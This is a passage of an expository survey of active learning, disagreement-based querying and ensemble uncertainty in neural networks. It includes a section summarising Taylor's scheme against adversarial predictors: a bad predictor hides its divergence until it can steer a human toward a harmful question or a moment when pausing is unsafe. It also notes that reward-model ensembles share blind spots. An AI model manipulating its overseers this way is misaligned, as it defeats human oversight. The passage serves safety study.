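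*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives another guarantee for cases where the real system is outside the class. Its method uses no-regret learning, in which the learner's average loss approaches that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. The method produces a near-optimal policy if some model in the class fits the training data well and the agent can draw on a good distribution of situations to explore. This guarantee covers the quality of the final policy and is weaker than KWIK's, which covers each individual answer. A good fit to the training data is not enough on its own, because the brightness rule in the tank example fitted its training data perfectly. Exploration that included sunny American tanks would expose that rule's error.

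## Choosing which questions to ask

A KWIK learner must handle whatever inputs its environment presents, whereas an active learner chooses which inputs to ask about. It has plenty of unlabelled cases, or can make up its own, but each label usually takes up somebody's time. Researchers therefore judge it by its *label complexity*, the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy. They compare this with the number needed in *passive learning*, in which people label cases drawn at random.

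The standard of success is also looser than in KWIK. Most of the theory again assumes i.i.d. data and requires only that the final classifier be wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases.

### Where the questions come from

Active learning has three standard settings. With *synthesized questions*, which theorists call membership queries, the learner may invent any input and ask for its label. In a *stream*, cases arrive one at a time and the learner decides immediately whether to ask about each. With a *pool*, the learner has a large collection of unlabelled cases and can ask about them in any order. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes the pool as apparently the most common setting in practice. Its example is classifying web pages, which a program can collect by the million but an expert has to read one by one.

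Synthesized questions give the learner the most freedom. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) shows when a learner choosing from a large enough pool needs nearly as few labels, for rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary through a fixed point. The data must cover every direction from that point, or the opposite direction, and must not be concentrated on any possible boundary. If either condition fails, there are data distributions for which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error ε, however large the pool, while a learner with synthesized questions needs only on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of 0.1%, ignoring constants, that is roughly 1,000 labels against 10. The pool learner needs more because the informative inputs rarely occur.

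### Asking only where the survivors disagree

The *region of disagreement* of a set of hypotheses *V* is the set of inputs on which at least two of them give different answers:

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : h(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some } h, g \in V\}$$

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) introduced the best-known algorithm that uses it, later called CAL after the three authors' initials. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) gives the algorithm in this form.

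1. Start with a budget of *n* labels and let *V* be the whole hypothesis class.
2. Take the next unlabelled case *x*.
3. If *x* is in DIS(*V*), request its label and delete every hypothesis in *V* that gives a different answer.
4. If *x* is not in DIS(*V*), don't ask, and leave *V* as it is.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return any hypothesis left in *V*.

Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm asks in exactly the same cases. According to Hanneke, people sometimes call this approach "mellow" because the learner asks only for labels it can't work out, and doesn't look for especially informative questions.

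If the unlabelled cases include no sunny American tank, the type rule and the brightness rule both remain in *V*, and CAL may well return the brightness rule in step 5. Returning a single rule discards the information needed to flag a picture of such a tank later, so a builder who wants warnings once the system is in use should keep *V* and continue to check new cases against it.

### One boundary, then two

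Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 blood samples sorted by the level of some marker, and patients need treatment if their level is above an unknown cut-off. An expert can say whether a given sample is above it. The cut-off can fall in 1,001 places, counting the two ends. A learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining range can therefore label all 1,000 samples correctly after ten questions. If it asked about ten random samples instead, about 180 would typically remain undecided.

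CAL does almost as well on a stream. It asks only about samples that fall between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. If the samples arrive in random order, the *m*-th falls in that gap with probability at most 2/*m*, so CAL asks at most about 14 questions on average over the 1,000 samples.

Now suppose that patients need treatment only if their level falls within a narrow band that contains ten neighbouring samples. Halving no longer works, because a negative answer about the middle sample doesn't show which side the band is on. The learner must first find a positive sample, which takes 91 labels on average if it picks samples at random. It can then find both ends of the band by halving, with fewer than 20 more questions. If the band contains only one sample, finding it by random search takes about 500 labels on average.

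When a fraction *w* of cases are positive, (1/*w*) ln(1/ε) random labels include a positive one with probability at least 1 − ε. For *w* = 1% and ε = 1%, this is 461 labels. In *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) note that a learner that can only request labels needs on the order of 1/ε labels to learn an arbitrary band, which is no better than passive learning. Given one positive example, the number falls to the order of log(1/ε). Until it has a positive example, CAL requests a label for every case it meets, because a tiny band could contain any of them.

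The learner also can't tell when to stop looking. If it has seen only negatives, it may correctly conclude that no band exists, but Hanneke points out that no finite number of labels can confirm it. That is a problem if the rare positives are the dangerous cases.

Beygelzimer and colleagues propose letting people search for examples. Someone building a hate-speech filter can find hate speech with a web search, whereas a random batch of text is unlikely to contain any. Formally, the learner presents its version space and the person looks for a case that every hypothesis in it gets wrong. If the learner starts with only the hypothesis "always negative", it is asking for one positive example. A counterexample also proves that the current hypothesis class is too simple, and the learner then moves to a richer one. The bar-fight learner in the previous section had no such check, so it kept predicting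 peace whenever Bob came in alone. The analysis assumes that if the person finds no counterexample, none exists, but people searching for a rare failure usually can't guarantee that.

### The disagreement coefficient

Steve Hanneke introduced a number in 2007 that separates the easy cut-off from the difficult band. Let *h*\* be the correct hypothesis, and let *B*(*h*\*, *r*) be the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction *r* of cases. The *disagreement coefficient* compares the share of cases on which any of these hypotheses disagree with *r* itself:

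$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr[x \in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))]}{r}$$

For a cut-off, the hypotheses that are wrong on at most 1% of cases have cut-offs within 1% of the true one on either side. They disagree only on that 2% of cases, so the coefficient is 2. For a band that covers 1% of cases, a hypothesis can place a tiny band anywhere outside the true one and still be wrong on barely more than 1% of cases. This puts every case in dispute, so the coefficient is about 100. Once the learner knows one positive example, every remaining band must include it, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the coefficient is then at most 4.

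The number of labels that CAL needs follows roughly from this. Suppose every surviving hypothesis is wrong on at most a fraction *r* of cases. To halve *r*, the learner has to process about *d*/*r* new cases, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible combination (1 for cut-offs and 2 for bands). At most a fraction θ*r* of those cases fall in the region of disagreement, so it asks about θ*d* of them. Getting from complete ignorance to an error of ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings. The bound that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove has one more logarithm than this rough argument gives:

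$$\tilde{O}\left(\theta(\varepsilon)\, d\, \log^2(1/\varepsilon)\right)$$

Passive learning typically needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels to reach error rate ε. Wiener and colleagues prove that, in those cases, CAL needs only a number polynomial in log(1/ε) if and only if the disagreement coefficient is also at most polynomial in log(1/ε). However, the coefficient depends on the correct hypothesis and the distribution of cases, and the learner knows neither at the start.

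### When answers can be wrong

CAL deletes a hypothesis after one contrary label, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct rule. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) describes the resulting trade-off between shrinking the version space quickly and keeping the best hypothesis.

Langford, Schapire and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning*, keep every hypothesis whose error on the data so far is within some margin of the lowest. Outside the region where these disagree, the learner fills in the predicted label itself. Inside the region, it asks with a calculated probability and weights each answer to compensate, so an answer that it had a one-in-four chance of requesting counts four times. After *n* cases, the largest term in their bound on the number of questions is

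$$4\,\theta\, e\, n$$

where *e* is the share of cases that fall in the region of disagreement and that even the best hypothesis gets wrong. With θ = 2, *e* = 5% and 10,000 cases, this comes to 4,000 questions. With θ = 10 it comes to 20,000, which is more than the number of cases, so the bound no longer guarantees any saving. Without errors in the region, the term disappears.

Persistent noise can reduce active learning's exponential saving in labels to a constant factor. Hanneke cites a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen that no bound based only on the overall noise rate can guarantee more than this. A constant-factor saving can still be worthwhile. When Langford and colleagues simulated several active learning algorithms on a wide range of labelled datasets, the algorithms usually beat passive learning, though the size of the advantage depended on how carefully the researchers tuned them.

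### Query by committee

CAL treats a case the same way whether one hypothesis in a million differs from the rest or the hypotheses split evenly. In 1992, Sebastian Seung, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky proposed *query by committee*, a method that responds to the amount of disagreement. The learner draws a few hypotheses at random from those that are still plausible and asks for a label when they disagree. If a fraction *p* of the plausible hypotheses predict yes, two drawn at random disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% for an even split and about 2% when one hypothesis in a hundred differs from the rest. The learner doesn't need to list all the plausible hypotheses, as long as it can sample them.

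Seung and three colleagues analysed the method in 1997. As Hanneke summarises their result, the method needs exponentially fewer labels than the known results for passive learning require, as long as the questions keep yielding at least a fixed amount of information. Cut-off rules meet this condition.

But the question that splits the hypotheses most evenly isn't always the most important one. Suppose 99% of the plausible hypotheses sort the tank pictures by brightness, with slightly different cut-offs, and 1% sort them by the type of tank. A committee of two hypotheses drawn at random will disagree about a sunny picture of an American tank only about one time in fifty, and most of its questions will be about exactly where to put the brightness cut-off. The ambiguities a committee detects therefore depend on how the builder samples its members.

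### Learning a robot's goal from comparisons

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined a committee with a safeguard against wrong answers. They wanted simulated robots to learn what behaviour a person prefers. Each hypothesis is a neural network that scores the robot's movements. The person sees two short movements and picks the better one, which rules out the networks that rank them the other way round.

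The learner keeps a committee of 16 networks. It generates movements and shows the person a pair only if the committee's disagreement score is above 0.75, on a scale where 0 means unanimity and 1 an even split. This requires at least five networks to differ from the rest. The learner collects ten answers at a time, and the builder sets in advance how many might be wrong. If that number is zero, a network is kept only if it matches all ten answers, so one false answer permanently excludes the correct scoring rule. If it is two, a network must match at least eight.

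Xie and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, with five runs each, against a method based on PEBBLE, an earlier preference-learning system. The table gives the average results for three of the tasks. The last column shows what the robot achieved when it used the true scoring rule.

| Task | False answers | PEBBLE-based method | Xie and colleagues | True scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
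| Swing up a pole on a cart | 0% | 143.3 | 137.8 | 148.6 |
| | 30% | 42.8 | 111.3 | |
| Two-legged walking | 0% | 444.4 | 459.4 | 472.9 |
| | 30% | 277.0 | 417.2 | |
| Humanoid standing up | 0% | 107.0 | 134.7 | 210.1 |
| | 30% | 69.3 | 106.5 | |

The new method copes much better with false answers, but it was tested with a program instead of people. The program answered using the true scoring rule, and the experimenters flipped a fixed share of its answers in every batch. In the main comparison, they gave the learner that share. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% false answers, setting the learner's assumed share to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero made performance much worse.

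Real errors would be less regular. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches would contain more than two errors, and each of those would break the guarantee for a learner that allows for only two. People's errors also wouldn't be random. Xie and colleagues mention that people misjudge movements that look very similar, and some of the pairs that split a committee most evenly may be similar in this way.

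### Boundary questions and conflict cases

Many practical systems fit one classifier, ask about the unlabelled case closest to its decision boundary, refit and repeat, without keeping a version space or a committee. The tutorial *Active Learning* describes this as a typical heuristic and warns that it produces a biased sample of labelled cases.

The bias is unhelpful when a learner has settled on the wrong feature. Suppose the tank classifier scores brightness from 0 to 100, with a boundary at 50, and the pool contains three new pictures.

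| Unlabelled picture | Brightness | Brightness rule | Type rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank in haze | 52 | Soviet, barely | Soviet |
| US tank in haze | 47 | US, barely | US |
| US tank in full sun | 85 | Soviet, with confidence | US |

The classifier requests labels for the two hazy pictures, and both labels fit both rules. They help it locate its brightness boundary more precisely but give no evidence that brightness is the wrong feature. Of the three pictures, only the sunny American tank separates the rules, but the classifier ranks it last because it is far from the boundary. Other hazy pictures might contradict the brightness rule, but a learner that allows for noise near its boundary may treat the contradiction as noise.

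If these two rules were CAL's only surviving hypotheses, it would ask about the sunny American tank and skip the hazy pictures. It is useful to ask about a *conflict case*, one on which rival explanations of the data give different answers, even if each gives its answer with high confidence. *Selective sampling with redundant views* describes co-testing, a method that looks for such cases directly. It trains separate learners on separate sets of features, each of which should be enough for the task, and asks about a random example on which they disagree. If one learner received only the brightness of each picture and another only the outline of the tank, they would agree about the hazy pictures and disagree about the sunny American tank. This works only because somebody divided the features so that each learner learned a different explanation.

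### Questions that people can't answer

A learner that can synthesize pictures can draw a sunny American tank instead of waiting for one to appear. But it has no reason to if all its hypotheses are about brightness. The picture that best divides its remaining hypotheses might be a grey rectangle of brightness 50. A person will see no tank in it and answer "not a Soviet tank". The learner infers that the cut-off is above 50 and tries a rectangle of brightness 75, which gets the same answer. After a few more honest answers, it concludes that only the very brightest pictures show Soviet tanks.

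When neither label properly applies to an image, the learner still treats the person's answer as evidence about where a boundary lies. The mathematics of choosing informative questions doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every input has a correct label that the person can supply. At the least, the person needs a way to reply that the question makes no sense, and the learner must not treat that reply as a negative label.

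Synthesized questions can also require more exact answers than people can give. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) considers flat boundaries that leave very few ordinary cases on one side. With perfect answers, a learner can find that rare class quickly by asking about points extremely far from normal data. But even an exponentially small amount of noise makes those answers useless. Drawing questions from a pool or stream avoids the worst of this problem, because each question is about something that really occurred.

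### Questions that could do harm

If the hypotheses are capable AI systems, one of them might influence which questions the person sees. Jessica Taylor discusses this in *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a response to a problem posed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A system has *n* predictors of how a human would answer questions. One is good, the others may be arbitrarily bad, and nobody knows which one is good. Christiano suggested searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and putting them to the human, so that the bad predictors lose credibility.

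Taylor objects that the search lets a bad predictor control which questions get asked. The bad predictor could agree with the good one on everything except one strange question that has bad results when a human reads it. The search for disagreement would then find that question and send it to the human. She thinks it fairly likely that the mixture would contain such a predictor.

Her remedy is to stop searching for questions and use the stream of questions that come up in the system's ordinary work. As in the version of KWIK with 100 experts, the system asks the human only when predictors with good records disagree significantly, and scores the predictors against the answer. She hoped to prove that the number of questions would be not much more than proportional to *n*. A bad predictor can still agree with the others until a particular question arises. But asking a question that arises naturally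 is unlikely to do harm, as long as the rest of the system works properly.

This protection makes the system depend on when the predictors disagree. They may disagree when it can't safely pause for an answer, and the bad ones could choose such a moment. Taylor's partial solution is to forecast which questions are likely to come up and ask in advance about one on which the predictors differ. To keep the original problem from returning, she would limit this search so that it doesn't examine the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of candidates. A choice among 1,000 forecast questions, for example, can carry at most about ten bits of information from the predictors to the human, which leaves little room for a carefully engineered message. But if the one question that separates the good predictor from the bad is rare, it may not be among the 1,000.

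## Getting competing hypotheses out of a neural network

KWIK learners and most active learners need either a list of the hypotheses that fit the data or a way to sample them. A neural network doesn't provide either. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so every setting of the weights is a separate hypothesis. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11.7 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 3.5 million digits. Training returns only one of the many settings that fit the data.

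Bayes' rule gives an ideal solution. It assigns each setting θ a posterior probability *p*(θ | *D*), which is high if θ fits the training data *D* well and was plausible beforehand. The forecast for a new input *x* is then an average over all settings, weighted by that probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

This is a softer version space, in which a hypothesis that fits badly gets little weight instead of being ruled out. Nobody can compute the integral for a large network. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) explains that researchers instead average over a handful of sampled parameter settings, and that the result depends on how accurate and varied the samples are.

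### Where the samples come from

The simplest method is a *deep ensemble*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell introduced in 2017. The builder trains the same network several times on the same data. Each run starts from different random weights and usually takes the examples in a different order, so it ends with different weights. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

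*Monte Carlo dropout*, from Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani (2016), needs only one training run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and passes the same input through the network many times, so each pass uses a slightly different network.

*Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares several other methods that approximate the posterior more directly. The Laplace method starts from the trained weights, measures how quickly the fit worsens in each direction, and samples from a bell-shaped distribution that is widest in the directions where the fit worsens most slowly. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts one of them to match the posterior as closely as possible.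 Markov chain Monte Carlo takes a long random walk through the possible weights, spending more time at the more probable settings.

The random walk is the most faithful method, but it requires the most computing. *Looking at the posterior* (Linander, Balabanov and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have managed it for a 20-layer image network with a great deal of computing. The researchers found that ensembles can misrepresent the true posterior but often come closer to it than more sophisticated approximations do.

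Drawing many samples doesn't guarantee varied hypotheses. Ulmer and colleagues trained 50 networks to identify three species of iris from the length and width of their petals, and also made 50 dropout passes through another network. They then tested a flower whose measurements were about equally far from those of all three species. Both methods gave less certain predictions, but these still favoured the same two species over the third, without any basis in the data.

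### From disagreement to a number

Each member of an ensemble outputs probabilities, so a builder needs a way to turn several sets of probabilities into one measure of disagreement. The usual measure uses *entropy*, which expresses the uncertainty in a forecast in bits:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

A 50–50 forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain forecast has an entropy of 0.

A label is worth requesting if it would help to show which hypothesis is right. So the quantity of interest is the expected fall in uncertainty about θ when the learner sees the label *y* for input *x*. This is the *mutual information* between the label and the weights:

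$$I(\theta; y) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y)$$

Here *H*(θ | *y*) is the uncertainty about θ that remains, on average, after seeing *y*. Everything also depends on *x* and the training data, which the notation leaves out. Neither term is practical to compute, because both concern millions of weights. But the uncertainty about the weights and the label together is the same whichever of them the learner finds out first:

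$$H(\theta) + H(y \mid \theta) = H(y) + H(\theta \mid y)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$I(\theta; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid \theta)$$

which involves only the entropy of labels. For an ensemble of *K* members with forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it becomes

$$I \approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged forecast. The second is the average entropy of the members' own forecasts, which researchers usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The difference is the members' disagreement, which they read as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two members each give the probability that a picture shows a Soviet tank.

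| Members' forecasts | Averaged forecast | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same averaged forecast, but a label would help choose between the members only in the first. The original definition gives the same figure for that pair. Before the label arrives, the two members are equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A "Soviet" label makes the odds nine to one in favour of the first member, and a "US" label makes them nine to one in favour of the second. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the label has removed 0.53 bits.

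Two networks that classify by brightness might produce the third pair for a photo of an American tank in sunlight. Both are wrong, but the measure gives no reason to ask a human.

Even when members differ, no single score can serve as the threshold for asking in every system. Linander and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small greyscale photographs and added varying amounts of noise to the test pictures. For a simple fully connected network, total entropy was a good guide to accuracy. For an attention-based network, accuracy was higher when disagreement was lower, but total entropy added little information once disagreement was fixed. They conclude that a builder must calibrate both scores for each type of network and dataset.

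### Equal on the test, different in use

An ensemble is useful only if training runs that look equally good can produce different rules. The best-known demonstration that they can is D'Amour, Heller and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data.

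One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2 days. But by the standard formula, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. In their simulations, the pair that the fitting procedure found depended on its starting value of *D*, so the spread of forecasts across many runs depended on how they had drawn the starting values.

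They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but their accuracy varied more on some of the harder tests.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
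| The same, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| The same, with motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Everyday objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in other models. They trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease. Two had almost identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. Accuracy varied little among 100 versions of a language model that rated how similar two sentences were, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

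These results are encouraging for ensembles in one respect, because disagreement rose on unfamiliar inputs. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. But they agreed on the other 49% of the ObjectNet pictures, and each copy was right on only 26%, so on average a pair must have shared a wrong answer on at least 23%. A larger classifier, which had first trained on a much bigger collection, had 25% disagreement and 52% accuracy on ObjectNet, so two copies again shared a wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures. Comparing the copies would not have revealed those errors.

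### When every member learns the same rule

Retraining a network on the same data varies very little. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a draft they have since replaced. One part comes from a hypothesis class that lacks the right rule, one from having drawn a particular training sample, and one from randomness in the training procedure, such as the starting weights. A deep ensemble varies only this randomness. Giving each member a different random selection of the training examples would vary the sample too, but it wouldn't help with the tanks, because every selection would still show Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud.

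Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that standard training tends to produce a simple rule based on the most conspicuous feature, and that training several networks separately doesn't remove this bias from any of them. They cite a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A network can learn to look for the drain. If every network in an ensemble had learned this, they would all miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hadn't been treated yet.

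*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that ensembles can fail even without a bias towards simple rules. In its example, inputs come from two regions, but all the training data come from the first, where each label is decided by a fair coin toss. In the second region the label is always the same, but nothing in the first region indicates whether it is 0 or 1. A single example from the second region would reveal the label, but no amount of data from the first would help. As with the trick coin, there is 1 bit of purely epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that training across many problems of this kind has taught every member of the ensemble to give the best available forecast, which is 50%. The measured disagreement is then zero.

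Young also considers models that fit a single dataset exactly, and proves that the variance of their answers to a new input *x*\* is

$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x^* \rVert^2$$

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and *P*_N *x*\* is the part of the input about which the training data carry no information. The formula is easy to try on the route-finding problem that Li and colleagues used to explain KWIK. The agent has observed that an edge with the numbers [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and that [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Suppose it trains an ensemble of linear models on those two facts. All the members agree that [0, 1, 1] costs 2, which is right. The observations leave the cost of [0, 0, 1] open, and there the members' estimates centre on 1, with a variance of α²/2. If α is 1, the estimates typically miss that centre by about 0.7, which is a clear warning. If α is 0.01, every member puts the cost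 within a few hundredths of 1, although the true cost is 0.

The ensemble finds the right gap in the data, but the strength of its warning depends on a setting that a KWIK learner doesn't have. Engineers usually choose this setting to make training run smoothly.

### Training hypotheses to differ

If separate training runs don't produce rival rules, a builder can train for them directly. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, needs labelled training data and a pool of unlabelled cases from the setting where the system will work. For the tanks, the pool could be pictures from the field showing both kinds of tank in all weathers. DivDis first learns hypotheses that differ on the pool, then uses a few labels to choose between them.

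1. Build one network with a shared body and several *heads*, which are separate output layers. Each head is one hypothesis.
2. Train every head to label the training data correctly.
3. At the same time, run the heads on the unlabelled pool and penalise each pair according to how much one head's answers reveal about the other's.
4. Penalise any head that gives an implausible mix of labels on the pool, such as "Soviet" for every picture.
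5. Rank the pool by how far apart the heads' predictions are, and ask a person to label the few cases at the top.
6. Keep the head that gets most of those labels right.

Let *E*ᵢ be head *i*'s error on the training data, *M*ᵢ its penalty for an implausible mix of labels, and *I*ᵢⱼ the amount that the answers of heads *i* and *j* reveal about each other. Steps 2 to 4 minimise one combined total, in which λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties:

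$$\sum_{i} \left(E_i + \lambda_2 M_i\right) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij}$$

Each *I*ᵢⱼ is the mutual information between two heads' answers across the whole pool. Lee and colleagues use it instead of rewarding disagreement because a head could disagree with another on every picture by reversing the other's answers, while still relying on the same feature. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of all four kinds of tank picture. A brightness head and its reverse always disagree, but either one's answer can be predicted from the other's, so their mutual information is 1 bit. A brightness head and a type head disagree on only half the pictures, but knowing one's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero and the penalty favours this pair.

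Lee and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs. In the training data, every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land, while the pool mixed birds and backgrounds. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. Each method had two members or heads.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
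| Ordinary ensemble, using labels to choose the better member | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Asking for labels raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by only 1.2 points, presumably because both members had learned to identify the birds only by the background. Labels helped far more when the heads had learned different rules. DivDis did better with four labels from the pool than two other methods did with 128. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, and a single label was enough to choose the better head.

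The method doesn't always outperform other methods. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it reached 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. A rival method called JTT reached 81.1% when the experimenters tuned it using the worst group's results, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

### Which disagreements deserve a question

Two networks that fit the same data will differ on many inputs that nobody cares about, such as random static. DivDis ignores these differences by treating two hypotheses as the same if they agree on every case in the pool, so questions like the one about the grey rectangle never arise.

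But DivDis can't discover an ambiguity unless the pool contains examples on which the rules disagree. If the field pictures include no sunny American tanks and no cloudy Soviet ones, the type rule and the brightness rule agree on the whole pool, so training doesn't push the heads to separate them. The number of heads is another limit, since two heads can't each represent a different rule when there are three plausible ones to cover. In a simple two-dimensional problem, Lee and colleagues found that 20 heads together covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the data, but a realistic image problem may have many more candidate rules.

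Within the pool, step 5 ranks cases only by how strongly the heads disagree, so a sharp disagreement over two harmless labels ranks above a milder one over a label that could get someone killed. To account for this, a builder has to include in the ranking how much harm a mistake could do.

Sometimes a person can choose between the heads without labelling anything. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On a training picture that combined a digit with a vehicle, both heads gave the same label, but Grad-CAM showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the task was about vehicles could pick the right head from that one picture.

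Step 6 has the same drawback as the last step of CAL, because a single head can't flag ambiguous cases later. A builder who wants those cases flagged has to keep the other heads, at least until the labels have clearly ruled them out.

### What happens as models grow

Several studies have found that ensemble members disagree less as networks get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks to read handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, their disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, while their accuracy stayed about the same. But disagreement still tended to be higher on pictures of clothing than on digits, and it distinguished the two slightly better than in narrower networks. A system that ranks cases by disagreement might therefore work as well with wider networks, whereas one that asks a human whenever disagreement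 passes a fixed threshold would ask less often.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble internally. Averages over large groups vary less than averages over small groups, so if each network already averages over many internal parts, separate networks will tend to agree. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by selecting different subsets of its weights, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. Kirsch notes that this result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

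The trend isn't universal. Rosso and colleagues found that estimated epistemic uncertainty fell with size in vision transformers, a common type of image network. In ResNets it rose with size under one form of variational inference, but not under dropout. When they combined dropout with a training method that seeks weight settings where small changes do little harm, estimated epistemic uncertainty rose with the amount of training data. There is no obvious reason for more examples to increase epistemic uncertainty, so this result supports Young's claim that such estimates partly measure the training procedure.

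*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for language models. It splits a model's avoidable prediction error into a part that disappears when several models' forecasts are pooled and a part that remains. The first part measures how much the models disagree. The second includes the errors that all the models share, which comparing them cannot reveal.

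Disagreement between models and the rest of their avoidable error both shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. In one family of models that differed only in their random seeds, the fitted trends imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts disagreement by about 31% and the remaining error by about 42%. If disagreement accounted for a fifth of the avoidable error at the smaller size, it would account for about 23% at the larger one. Ensembles therefore appear to capture a growing share of the avoidable error, even as the total falls. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how well any model could predict the text. Among larger models, disagreement also identified the passages where the models fell furthest short of a reference model better than a single model's entropy did.

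These results are for models with separate training histories, which few builders can afford. A cheaper method is to train one model part of the way and then make several copies, each of which sees the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the share of disagreement lost in this way is roughly

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

where *b*/*T* is the fraction of training that the copies share. Sharing the first tenth of training already costs about 31% of the disagreement, and sharing half of it costs about 63%. Many builders economise further with LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights alone and trains only a small set of additional ones. When copies shared 62.5% of their training, LoRA reduced their disagreement by a further factor of two to four, leaving roughly 8% to 15% of what independent models would show.

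Adding a penalty for agreement increased disagreement at every model size, but it also made the individual members worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. Members can always differ more by making more mistakes. A learner needs members that fit the known data equally well but differ on cases the data leave open, so DivDis applies these two requirements to separate sets of data.

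The loss of disagreement matters particularly for *reward models*, networks that score an AI system's outputs according to what people seem to prefer. Developers commonly make a reward model by training an existing language model further on human judgments. If all the members of an ensemble start from the same language model, they share nearly all of their training history, so they could easily give the same high score to an output that people would dislike. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured predictions of text, so their percentages may not carry over to reward scores. But a developer who lets a system act without asking a human whenever such reward models agree is relying on the kind of ensemble that lost the most disagreement in their experiments.

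## Representing uncertainty by joint predictions

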